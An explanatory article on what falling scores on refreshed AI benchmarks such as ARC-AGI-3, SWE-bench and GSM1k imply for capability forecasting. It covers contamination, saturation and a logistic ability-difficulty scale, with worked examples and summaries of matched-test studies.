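# What falling scores on new benchmark versions tell forecasters of AI capabilities

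## What is a score collapse, and why does it trouble forecasters?

By March 2026, AI models had come close to solving the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation builds to test AI. The foundation released a third version that month, and no leading model reached 1% on it, The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on the third version, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

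A score collapse is a sharp drop in the best models' scores when a new version of a test replaces the old one, even though the models haven't changed. Such drops make it harder to forecast AI capabilities from test results. On a chart, the best ARC-AGI score climbs almost to the top, drops to the bottom in a day, and climbs again within eight months. Forecasters have to decide which of those movements, if any, reflected changes in what AI could do.

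### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, shows a common way to build one. Its makers collected bug reports and similar requests that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. Hidden tests check that the change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a task counts as solved only if every test passes. The score is the share of tasks solved.

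The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. In late 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the highest scores on ARC-AGI.

A test barely separates strong models near the top of its scoring range or weak models near the bottom. The practical ceiling can lie below 100%. OpenAI had engineers review 138 troublesome tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task edition of SWE-bench, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. With about 82 faulty tasks, a model that earned every point fairly might stall near 84%. Near the floor, Inception's Mercury 3 Preview and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.17% and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize tested them in October 2026, a gap too small to rank them by.

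A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes the leading models. ARC-AGI-1 is a clear example, since the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5%.

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or their answers, in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an example. After answering one problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base also wrote out the next four, which were not in its prompt, including a typing error in the original. The paper distinguishes contamination from "benchmaxxing", where a developer trains on similar tasks without using the test items.

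The last term is the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. It reached 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Four kinds of refresh

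A refresh replaces a benchmark with a new version that has new tasks, new rules or both. There are four kinds of refresh, and a fall in score means something different after each.

The simplest kind of new version is a fresh sample of tasks made by the same method as the old one. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two benchmarks that *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes, regularly add recently published questions and programming problems. If the new tasks are exactly as hard as the old ones, a fall in score points to an inflated old score, because a model whose old score reflected its ability should do equally well on both. But a fall can also come from harder questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared original questions with rewordings on four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest ending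 for a passage, even uncontaminated models did about 21 points worse on the rewordings, because rewording had made the questions harder for all models. A recent test can also be contaminated, since a question published last week may repeat one that has been online for years.

Sometimes a benchmark's makers keep the format and raise the difficulty. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, used the same coloured grids as the first version, but its tasks took people longer. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people needed about 300 seconds per task, up from 30. OpenAI's o3 model scored 53% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new. Forecasters should expect a fall when the tasks get harder, even if the model's old score was not inflated. Inflation in the old score may also explain part of the fall, but the two scores alone cannot show how much.

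ARC-AGI-3 tests a different activity from its predecessors. In the earlier versions, a model has to infer the rule behind a few example grids. In the third, it plays a small game without instructions and has to work out what counts as winning. The scoring also changed, and a model that takes ten times as many moves as the human baseline to finish a level earns 1% for that level. A fall in scores after such a change may come from poor exploration, inefficient play, an unhelpful harness or the difficulty of the games. It is therefore very weak evidence about how well models solve grid puzzles, and The Decoder calls the scores on the old and new versions incomparable.

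A refresh can also repair the existing set of tasks rather than replace it. SWE-bench Verified began that way in 2024, when OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500. Removing tasks whose tests reject correct answers should raise scores, so a fall would suggest that the old grading had accepted wrong answers or that the cleaning had removed mostly easy tasks. Regrading can change a score even when the tasks stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 at first measured models against the second-best human tester, so one lucky early guess by that person could set the standard for a level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a baseline less sensitive to such outliers, so a model that plays exactly as before now gets a different score.

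### The hollow score and the harder test

One possible explanation for a score collapse is that models had trained on the old test, or something very like it, and the new version shows how little they had learned. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contaminated scores overstate capability and that the apparent rate of progress diverges from the real one. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce, for at least some tasks, either the original human fix or the exact details of the problem.

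*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers may have trained models for the benchmark without access to its official test tasks. Those tasks were kept private, so nobody could simply memorise them, but a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. As evidence, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own number-to-colour code while reasoning, though the prompt never mentioned it. This is good evidence that the model was familiar with ARC data, but it doesn't show how many points that familiarity was worth.

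Forecasters have drawn large conclusions from this kind of fall. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited the score as clear evidence that leading models fell far short of human-level general intelligence, and predicted that models two years later would be only somewhat better. About a year and a half later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the same benchmark. The post may well have been right about o3, but it badly underestimated the pace of progress, at least on this test.

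Another interpretation is that scores fall only because the new test is harder. A student who gets 95% in school algebra and 5% in a university exam is still good at school algebra. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, argues along these lines in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. He says that a model that solves a benchmark will also solve similar tasks, unless it was trained outright on the test, and that people are wrong to expect more than that. The newsletter Understanding AI describes an example that fits this view. After models saturated MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, its lead author helped write the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at release scored 13.4%. That low score is no reason to think that models had failed to learn what MMLU tests.

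Measurements of contamination so far are only partly reassuring for forecasters. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two recent models lost 13 and 16 points when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so not all of the drop is necessarily inflation. Even if it were, a 16-point loss is much smaller than a fall to zero. Xiao and Cheng found that contamination raised scores but hardly altered the order of 47 public models, with a rank correlation of 0.997 between the ordinary table and one built on reworded questions. This is more reassuring for someone choosing between models than for someone drawing a trend line, because contamination that lifts every new model equally preserves the ranking but still exaggerates the slope. The models they tested are also old, from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation.

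Both readings can be partly true of the same collapse. Running the same models on a fresh test matched to the old benchmark would help separate them. If the models keep their old scores there, the hollow-score reading fails for that benchmark, and the whole fall comes from the new test's difficulty or other features. Such matched tests are scarce, which is one reason researchers have tried to place models and benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty, as in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*.

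### Why benchmarks get replaced

Mostly because they saturate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, with 14 in the top band. Their index starts from the gap between the best and the fifth-best score on a benchmark, divided by the statistical error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation = exp(−R²)

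When the top five models' scores are within the margin of error of each other, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. The authors call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

The "nearly half" figure depends a good deal on how the error is calculated. To stop very large test sets from dominating, the study uses the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself. For a 500-task benchmark where the top model scores 81% and the fifth scores 78%, this gives an error of about 12 points and a saturation index of 0.94, which is classed as very high. Using all 500 tasks reduces the error to 2.6 points and the index to 0.25, which the study would label low. In the study's own sensitivity check, switching between these two settings barely changes the ranking of benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in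 the same saturation band. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate than about how many have.

Age and size are the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older benchmarks and smaller ones more saturated. Age alone has a modest effect that is not statistically significant. Among benchmarks under two years old, 43% are saturated, compared with 55% of those over five. The 43% is more striking for a forecaster, because it means that many benchmarks stop separating the leading models within two years. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but with only four private benchmarks against 56 public ones, the study was unlikely to detect one. Benchmarks written by experts took longer to saturate, though ARC-AGI, one of the examples, has since become saturated too.

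The index measures how closely models' scores are crowded together, wherever on the scale they fall. Five models with scores clustered near zero would also get a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call this crowding stagnation when the scores are far from the ceiling. They don't treat saturation as a defect in itself, because saturation on a valid benchmark may mean that models have mastered the skill it tests.

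Safety researchers have used low scores as an upper bound on a model's abilities, to argue that it cannot yet do something dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how that argument weakens as models reach top scores on one test after another. Benchmarks are also replaced because of faulty tasks, and the replacement may be no better. OpenAI recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but later withdrew the advice, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

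Future benchmark refreshes will probably be harder to interpret than past ones. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) argues that text-only, easily graded tasks that experts finish within hours no longer work as benchmarks, and that new benchmarks will have to give up at least one of those features. Refreshes will therefore change the kind of task more often, and old and new scores are least related when that happens.

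### Three things to forecast

How much a collapse should worry a forecaster depends on what the forecast is about. Some forecasts are about future scores on the same test, such as the best published result on SWE-bench Pro by the end of next year. The published score resolves such a forecast even if contamination inflated it, so the forecaster doesn't need to correct for inflation. The bigger risk is assuming that a low launch score will stay low. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

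A forecast may instead be about scores on a matched fresh test, which measures how well a model does on unseen tasks of the same kind. Here the full amount of inflation in the original score matters, and the forecaster usually has to estimate it because few benchmarks come with such a test.

Many people who read benchmark scores want to predict performance in real work, but even a clean score may mislead them. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, says that in 2020 a system able to answer the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark would have seemed likely to affect the economy far more than models did when they were getting about half the questions right. He suspects that long, messy jobs may be inherently hard to capture in any benchmark, a problem that new questions would not fix.

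## What can one score near the ceiling and one near the floor reveal?

A model whose score collapses might get 92% on the old test and 2% on the new one. The 90-point difference means little, because the tests differ in difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind published in late 2025, provides a common scale for comparing the two scores.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

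The paper predicts a model's score on a benchmark with one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings.

The slope, α, sets how quickly the score climbs as ability passes difficulty. It is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, since a model that can solve one can soon solve most of the others, and low when the tasks range from easy to very hard. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Its curve is S-shaped, almost flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

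Inverting the formula converts a score p into a logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which equals α(C − D). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 92% has a logit of about 2.5, and 2% has a logit of about −4. If ability grows steadily, a benchmark's score follows an S-curve over time, while its logit rises in a straight line.

Exam designers use nearly the same formula, called item response theory, to compare pupils who answered different questions. They apply it to single questions, whereas the paper applies it to whole benchmarks because only an average score is available for many of them. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark in half would double its weight in the results without adding any data.

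Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, but all three can be estimated from scores because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose that model A scores 80% on test X and 30% on test Y, and that both tests have a slope of 1. The logits are 1.39 and −0.85, so Y is about 2.2 units harder than X. If model B has been tested only on Y and scored 50%, it is 0.85 units more able than A and should score about 90% on X. If other tests have already shown how far apart two models are in ability, the gap between their scores on a new test can be used to estimate its slope.

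The actual fit uses all the models and benchmarks together, adjusting every ability, difficulty and slope to make the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores as small as possible, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The paper therefore sets the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

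### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an old test has a difficulty of −2.5 and a new one has a difficulty of +4, both with a slope of 1. The best model has an ability of 0 when the new test replaces the old one.

| Ability | Old test (difficulty −2.5) | New test (difficulty +4) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 92% | 2% |
| 1 | 97% | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 12% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 27% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 50% |
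| 5 | 99.9% | 73% |

Ability rises by one unit in each row, but the published scores would make progress look uneven. On the old test, the gains shrink from 10 points to 5, then to 2, then to fractions of a point, as if progress had stalled. At the refresh, the best score drops by 90 points. The next unit of ability adds only 3 points on the new test, which looks like a model stuck at the floor. Then, between abilities of 2 and 5, the score rises from 12% to 73%, which forecasters could easily mistake for a breakthrough.

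How long the model stays near the floor depends on the slope. A score of 2% shows only that α(C − D) is about −4. The new test's difficulty could be four units above the model's ability with a slope of 1, or one unit above it with a slope of 4. The paper found that the ability of frontier models grows by about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, the best model would take about seven years to reach 50% on the shallow test and less than two on the steep one. A launch score near zero gives almost no clue which test it is. For a similar reason, according to the paper, its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are very uncertain and probably too high, because most of their scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

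The formula also shows what the size of a collapse measures. With D₁ as the difficulty of the old test and D₂ as that of the new one, the fall in logits is:

α(C − D₁) − α(C − D₂) = α(D₂ − D₁)

The model's ability cancels out. In the example, the fall is 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 logits, which equals the gap in difficulty between the two tests. A weaker model with an ability of −1 would drop from 82% to 0.7%, also a fall of 6.5 logits. So if the formula is right and the slopes are equal, the size of the fall depends only on how much harder the new test is, and it provides no evidence about how fast AI is improving.

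### Why scores near 50% are the most informative

The two scores together still contain some information about ability, though less than a single score in the middle of the range would. To see why, consider a test with n equally hard tasks. One extra unit of ability raises the score at a rate of αp(1−p), where p is the current score. With a slope of 1, that is 25 points per unit at a score of 50%, 7 points at 92% and less than 2 points at 2%. Luck also moves the score, with a variance of p(1−p)/n. Statisticians define the information in a score as the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

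[αp(1−p)]² ÷ [p(1−p)/n] = nα²p(1−p)

The information is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the information. On a 100-task test with a slope of 1, the standard error is 0.20 units at a score of 50%, 0.38 at 92% and 0.75 at 2%. The new test in the example would need about 1,400 tasks to be as informative as a 100-task test on which the model scored 50%.

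With 100 tasks each, the old and new tests together would give a standard error of 0.34, but only if the forecaster knows both difficulties and slopes exactly and the curve really runs from 0% to 100%. Small faults in a test can shift the ability estimate a lot when the score is near either end. If 5% of the old test's tasks are broken and no model can pass them, a score of 92% is 92 out of a possible 95, which puts the model about 3.5 units above the test's difficulty instead of 2.5. The same fault would shift the estimate by only 0.1 units for a model scoring 50%. If one percentage point of the 2% score came from a lucky guess, the estimated ability would be too high by about 0.8 units.

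A perfect score on the old test and a zero on the new one are even less informative. Suppose each test has only 20 tasks, and the model solves all of the old ones and none of the new. A perfect score would be unlikely (less than a 5% chance) if the model's ability were below −0.7, and so would a zero if its ability were above 2.2. The two results only place the model's ability within a range almost three units wide, which is about five years of progress at 0.55 units a year.

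Adding a test of middling difficulty narrows the range considerably. On a test with a difficulty of 1 and the same slope, the model would score 27% at the time of the refresh and 50% one unit of ability later. Its score would rise by 23 points, compared with 5 on the old test and 3 on the new one. If the middling test also had 100 tasks, adding it would cut the standard error from 0.34 to 0.19. A middling test can also help detect a misleading score. If the model's real ability were −1 and something had inflated its result on the old test, it would score about 12% on the middling test instead of 27%.

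The middling test can be old or new, as long as the leading models score somewhere in the middle of its range and enough other models have been tested on it to establish its difficulty. Epoch AI applies a similar rule when it rates models in a single field such as mathematics. It rates a model only if the model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

### What the paper found

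The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the tests.

The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was close to a straight line, although the formula contains no dates and does not favour steady growth. During the same period, individual benchmarks saturated and harder ones replaced them. The steady rise through these changes is fairly good evidence that models had not become less able when scores fell on the new benchmarks.

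As an outside check, the paper compared its ability scores with the time horizons that the research organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. Among models not used to fit the relationship between the two, ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data for the comparison typically explained about 62%.

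The paper also tested whether progress had sped up. Its method fits a line with one bend to the frontier models' abilities and raises an alarm if the slope after the bend is at least twice the slope before it. In simulations where the speed of progress doubled, the alarm usually came within two or three months. But it also went off, on average, in 38% of simulations where the speed hadn't changed. In the real data, the bend came in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold. With so many false alarms, this near miss would be weak evidence of a speedup on its own.

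Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) strengthened the case by examining four measures of progress. Three of them sped up at about the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On those measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

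The paper makes its forecast by extending the line. This gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, up from 2.65 for GPT-5, and a time horizon of 17 weeks (range 2.6 to 30 weeks). The paper calls the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. The same method applied in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models were about to arrive.

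### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the same formula with newer data, and rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, and a single score means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

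The same two models had abilities of 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 index points. Converted to index points, the trend of 0.55 units a year is 13 points a year, and the forecast for October 2028 is about 192. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found a similar pace of 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models in September 2024, while models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

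Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in late October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since overtaken them, and the best score is now 173. That is somewhat above the September trend line's projection of about 169 for early December, but within its 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175.

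The index shows a much less dramatic change than ARC-AGI-3 does. Between March and November 2026, the best ARC-AGI-3 score went from the floor to the ceiling, while the best index score rose from about 159 to 173. That rise of about 14 points is more than the 9 or 10 the trend would have added, but it is far too small to indicate a jump from incompetence to mastery.

Small differences on the index deserve some caution, because every new batch of results changes the whole fit. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in the September data, but Epoch AI's index page for it, *Claude Opus 4.5*, now lists the same model at 152. Part of the frontier's four-point lead over its trend line may come from the same kind of shift.

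### Objections to a single scale

The most obvious objection is that no single number can describe a model's skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the recent pace. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra overall but higher on software engineering, at 167. Skills that benchmarks cover poorly can lag further behind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

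Still, a general ability does seem to exist. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that covers six benchmarks. It compared several ways of explaining which models got which questions right. Using a single general ability scored 0.90 on held-out data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. Many of the models are variants of a few originals, so this is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

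Uneven skills can make a score collapse more misleading when the new version changes the test's format. ARC-AGI-2 kept the puzzle format of the first version, so a model's general ability should predict its scores on both versions fairly well. But if models were worse at exploring the games of ARC-AGI-3 than at most other things, the formula would treat that weakness as extra difficulty in the test. A forecaster would then expect scores to recover slowly, when a little training on games might be enough to raise them.

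Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the distances on the index come largely from the choice of curve. IQ has the same problem, since nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145. The logistic curve is a convention, and other curves fit the data about equally well. The paper itself tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted slightly better (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864).

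The choice of curve hardly matters for many purposes. Lewis notes that the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so changing the curve would not alter its broad picture. But the curves differ most at the ends of the scoring range, where the two scores in a collapse lie. In the worked example, the logistic curve makes the new test 6.5 units harder than the old one. On a straight line with the same slope at 50%, a score of 92% places the model 1.7 units above the old test's difficulty, and a score of 2% places it 1.9 units below the new test's, so the new test is only 3.6 units harder. The data give no good reason to prefer either answer, so a precise difficulty gap estimated from a collapse mostly reflects the assumed curve.

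Contamination biases the estimates because the formula has no term for it. If one developer's models have trained on test answers, the fit overestimates their ability. If all models have gained equally on one benchmark, the fit underestimates that benchmark's difficulty. In a collapse, any inflation of the old score adds directly to the apparent difficulty gap. The 6.5 logits in the example could be entirely real difficulty, or 5.5 of difficulty and 1 of inflation. A matched fresh test could distinguish these cases, but the two scores alone cannot.

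The paper looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks by comparing nine benchmarks on which major developers had publicised scores with ten on which they had not. Models looked 0.12 units more able on the publicised ones, which is between two and three months of progress, but chance could easily have produced the difference. This is mildly reassuring about the overall trend, but not about any particular old score, because an average over nine benchmarks could hide a badly contaminated one. The comparison would also miss any inflation that both groups share.

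The last objection is that benchmark makers often calibrate their tests to the best AI of the day instead of to human performance, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out. Lewis argues that this could distort the trend. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come partly from a change in the tests. He thinks METR's time horizons could have the same flaw, because they combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that may separate models more sharply.

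One reply is that when the paper's scale was refitted 100 times with a random selection of benchmarks removed, the trend stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the runs. No small group of benchmarks is producing the trend, though the check would not reveal a bias common to all the recent ones. WeirdML's steady pace fits Lewis's account, since it is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope. But Epoch AI offers another explanation: WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Lewis himself calls the evidence for his account far from conclusive.

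If he is right, forecasters should be less confident that progress sped up in 2024. Benchmark makers aim a new version at tasks that the leading models still fail. A maker who wants the next version to last longer will make it harder, so the drop in scores from one version to the next will be larger even if AI is improving at the same rate as before.

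## How much of a fall shows that the old score was inflated?

To separate inflation from added difficulty, researchers have built new tests designed to match the old ones. The tests for image recognition and school mathematics are more closely matched than those for coding and competition problems. Most of the falls in score were under 15 points, and inflation explained only part of them.

### What makes a fresh test "matched"

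Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a fall between an old test and a new one into inflation, added difficulty and luck, in that order:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

A is a model's accuracy, S is the old test and S′ is the new one. D is all the tasks the old recipe could have produced, and D′ is all the tasks the new recipe could produce. Inflation is how much better the model does on the old test's tasks than on others of the same kind. Added difficulty is how much harder the model finds the new recipe's tasks than the old recipe's. Luck comes from drawing a limited sample of tasks, and it shrinks as the test grows.

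Researchers can observe only the total fall in a score, not how much of it comes from inflation and how much from harder tasks. Suppose a model scores 92% on the old test and 80% on the new one. If the added difficulty lowers the score by 5 points, inflation accounts for the other 7, but if it lowers the score by 12, inflation accounts for none of the fall. When the new tasks closely match the old ones in difficulty, most of the fall is inflation.

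For a fall to show how inflated the old score was, the makers have to draw the new tasks from the same kind of source as the old ones and select them in the same way. They also have to check that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones, either for people or for models too old to have trained on the original test. The scoring has to stay the same too, including the prompt, the harness and the program that reads the answers.

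Even a perfectly matched test can't detect the effect of training a model on thousands of lookalike tasks, as may have happened with ARC-AGI, because that training raises scores on both the old test and the matched one. The gain is real for unseen tasks of the same kind, but it may be of very little use in forecasting performance on other kinds of work.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test images for almost a decade, which was good reason to suspect that the scores were inflated.

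Recht and colleagues rebuilt both tests. For ImageNet, they gathered Flickr photos uploaded at around the same time as the originals. For CIFAR-10, they went back to the larger image collection that its makers had used. They followed the original labelling instructions and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Luck could explain only about one point of this. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the rankings barely changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

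ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new test. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most points, but they lost the fewest.

This argument is a little weaker because scores near the ceiling move less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell by 12.5, from 85.6% to 73.1%. On the probit scale, which straightens an S-curve much as the logit does, both falls are 0.45. This pattern would appear if the new test were harder by the same amount for every model, or if inflation had lifted every model's old score equally. Recht and colleagues admit they couldn't rule out the second explanation.

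They did show how easily the difficulty could have changed. For each candidate image, they asked roughly ten paid online workers whether it showed the object, and recorded the share who said yes. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled images, using a different rule for those shares each time. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version that matched the original test's shares most closely. It fell by 3.2 points on the second version and rose by 2.1 on the one with the most widely recognised images. The choice of rule therefore changed average accuracy by up to 13.9 points, which is more than the fall the researchers were trying to explain.

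The closest match was harder than the original too. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the Flickr pool contained many doubtful images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr image with eight votes out of ten was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to have got those votes by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the original images averaged 85.2% of the votes and the new ones 80.7%, although the earlier count had put the new ones slightly ahead. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Inflation may account for some of that remainder, but so may other differences between the two sets.

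Anyone who rebuilds a language benchmark from a pool that is harder or easier than the original runs the same risk. Testing people on both versions doesn't fully remove that risk. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, though the models did worse.

Recht and colleagues estimate that the loss of accuracy on the new ImageNet test was equal to about five years of progress, so forecasters who relied on the old scores would have much overestimated how well models would do on slightly different photographs. But the improvement from one model to the next was real and carried over in full to the new test.

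### GSM1k

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the top models scored over 95% on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a matched version built at the data company Scale AI. Comparing scores on the two sets probably gives the cleanest measurement of inflation in a language benchmark.

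People wrote all the problems without help from AI, after seeing three examples from GSM8K and a target number of solution steps. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept the 1,205 whose answers were closest in size to those in GSM8K, since models make more mistakes with large numbers.

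The difficulty checks were unusually thorough. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from the old test and 4.36 from the new one, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this check adds little because those models solved very few problems in either set.

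The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, showed a gap at almost every size. The frontier models of the time showed little or none, and some of Anthropic's Claude models did better on the new problems. With tests of this size, luck can produce a gap of about 3 points in either direction for a model scoring 85%. The larger gaps are therefore real, but a gap of 1 or 2 points for a single model can't be distinguished from luck.

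Memorised questions explain only part of the inflation. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text, a sign that they had seen it, tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was modest (0.36). One of the most inflated models showed little sign of having seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training had indirectly exposed it to the correct reasoning steps. Developers can also inflate a score by training on similar problems or by choosing the model version that happens to score best on the benchmark.

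Models with inflated scores could still do mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap between its old and new scores, and Mistral seems unlikely to have kept the test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, so having seen some of them no longer helps much.

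### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team led by researchers at Apple, altered old problems instead of writing new ones. It turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. A model that understands a problem should solve the variants about as often as the original.

Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants, but the strongest ones lost little. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9% and OpenAI's o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%, while o1-mini gained 1.5 points. Google's Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Phi-2 from 53.0% to 41.4%. Gemma-7b's reported fall was 24 points, but its score on the variants is identical to that of its instruction-tuned version, so that score may be a copying error.

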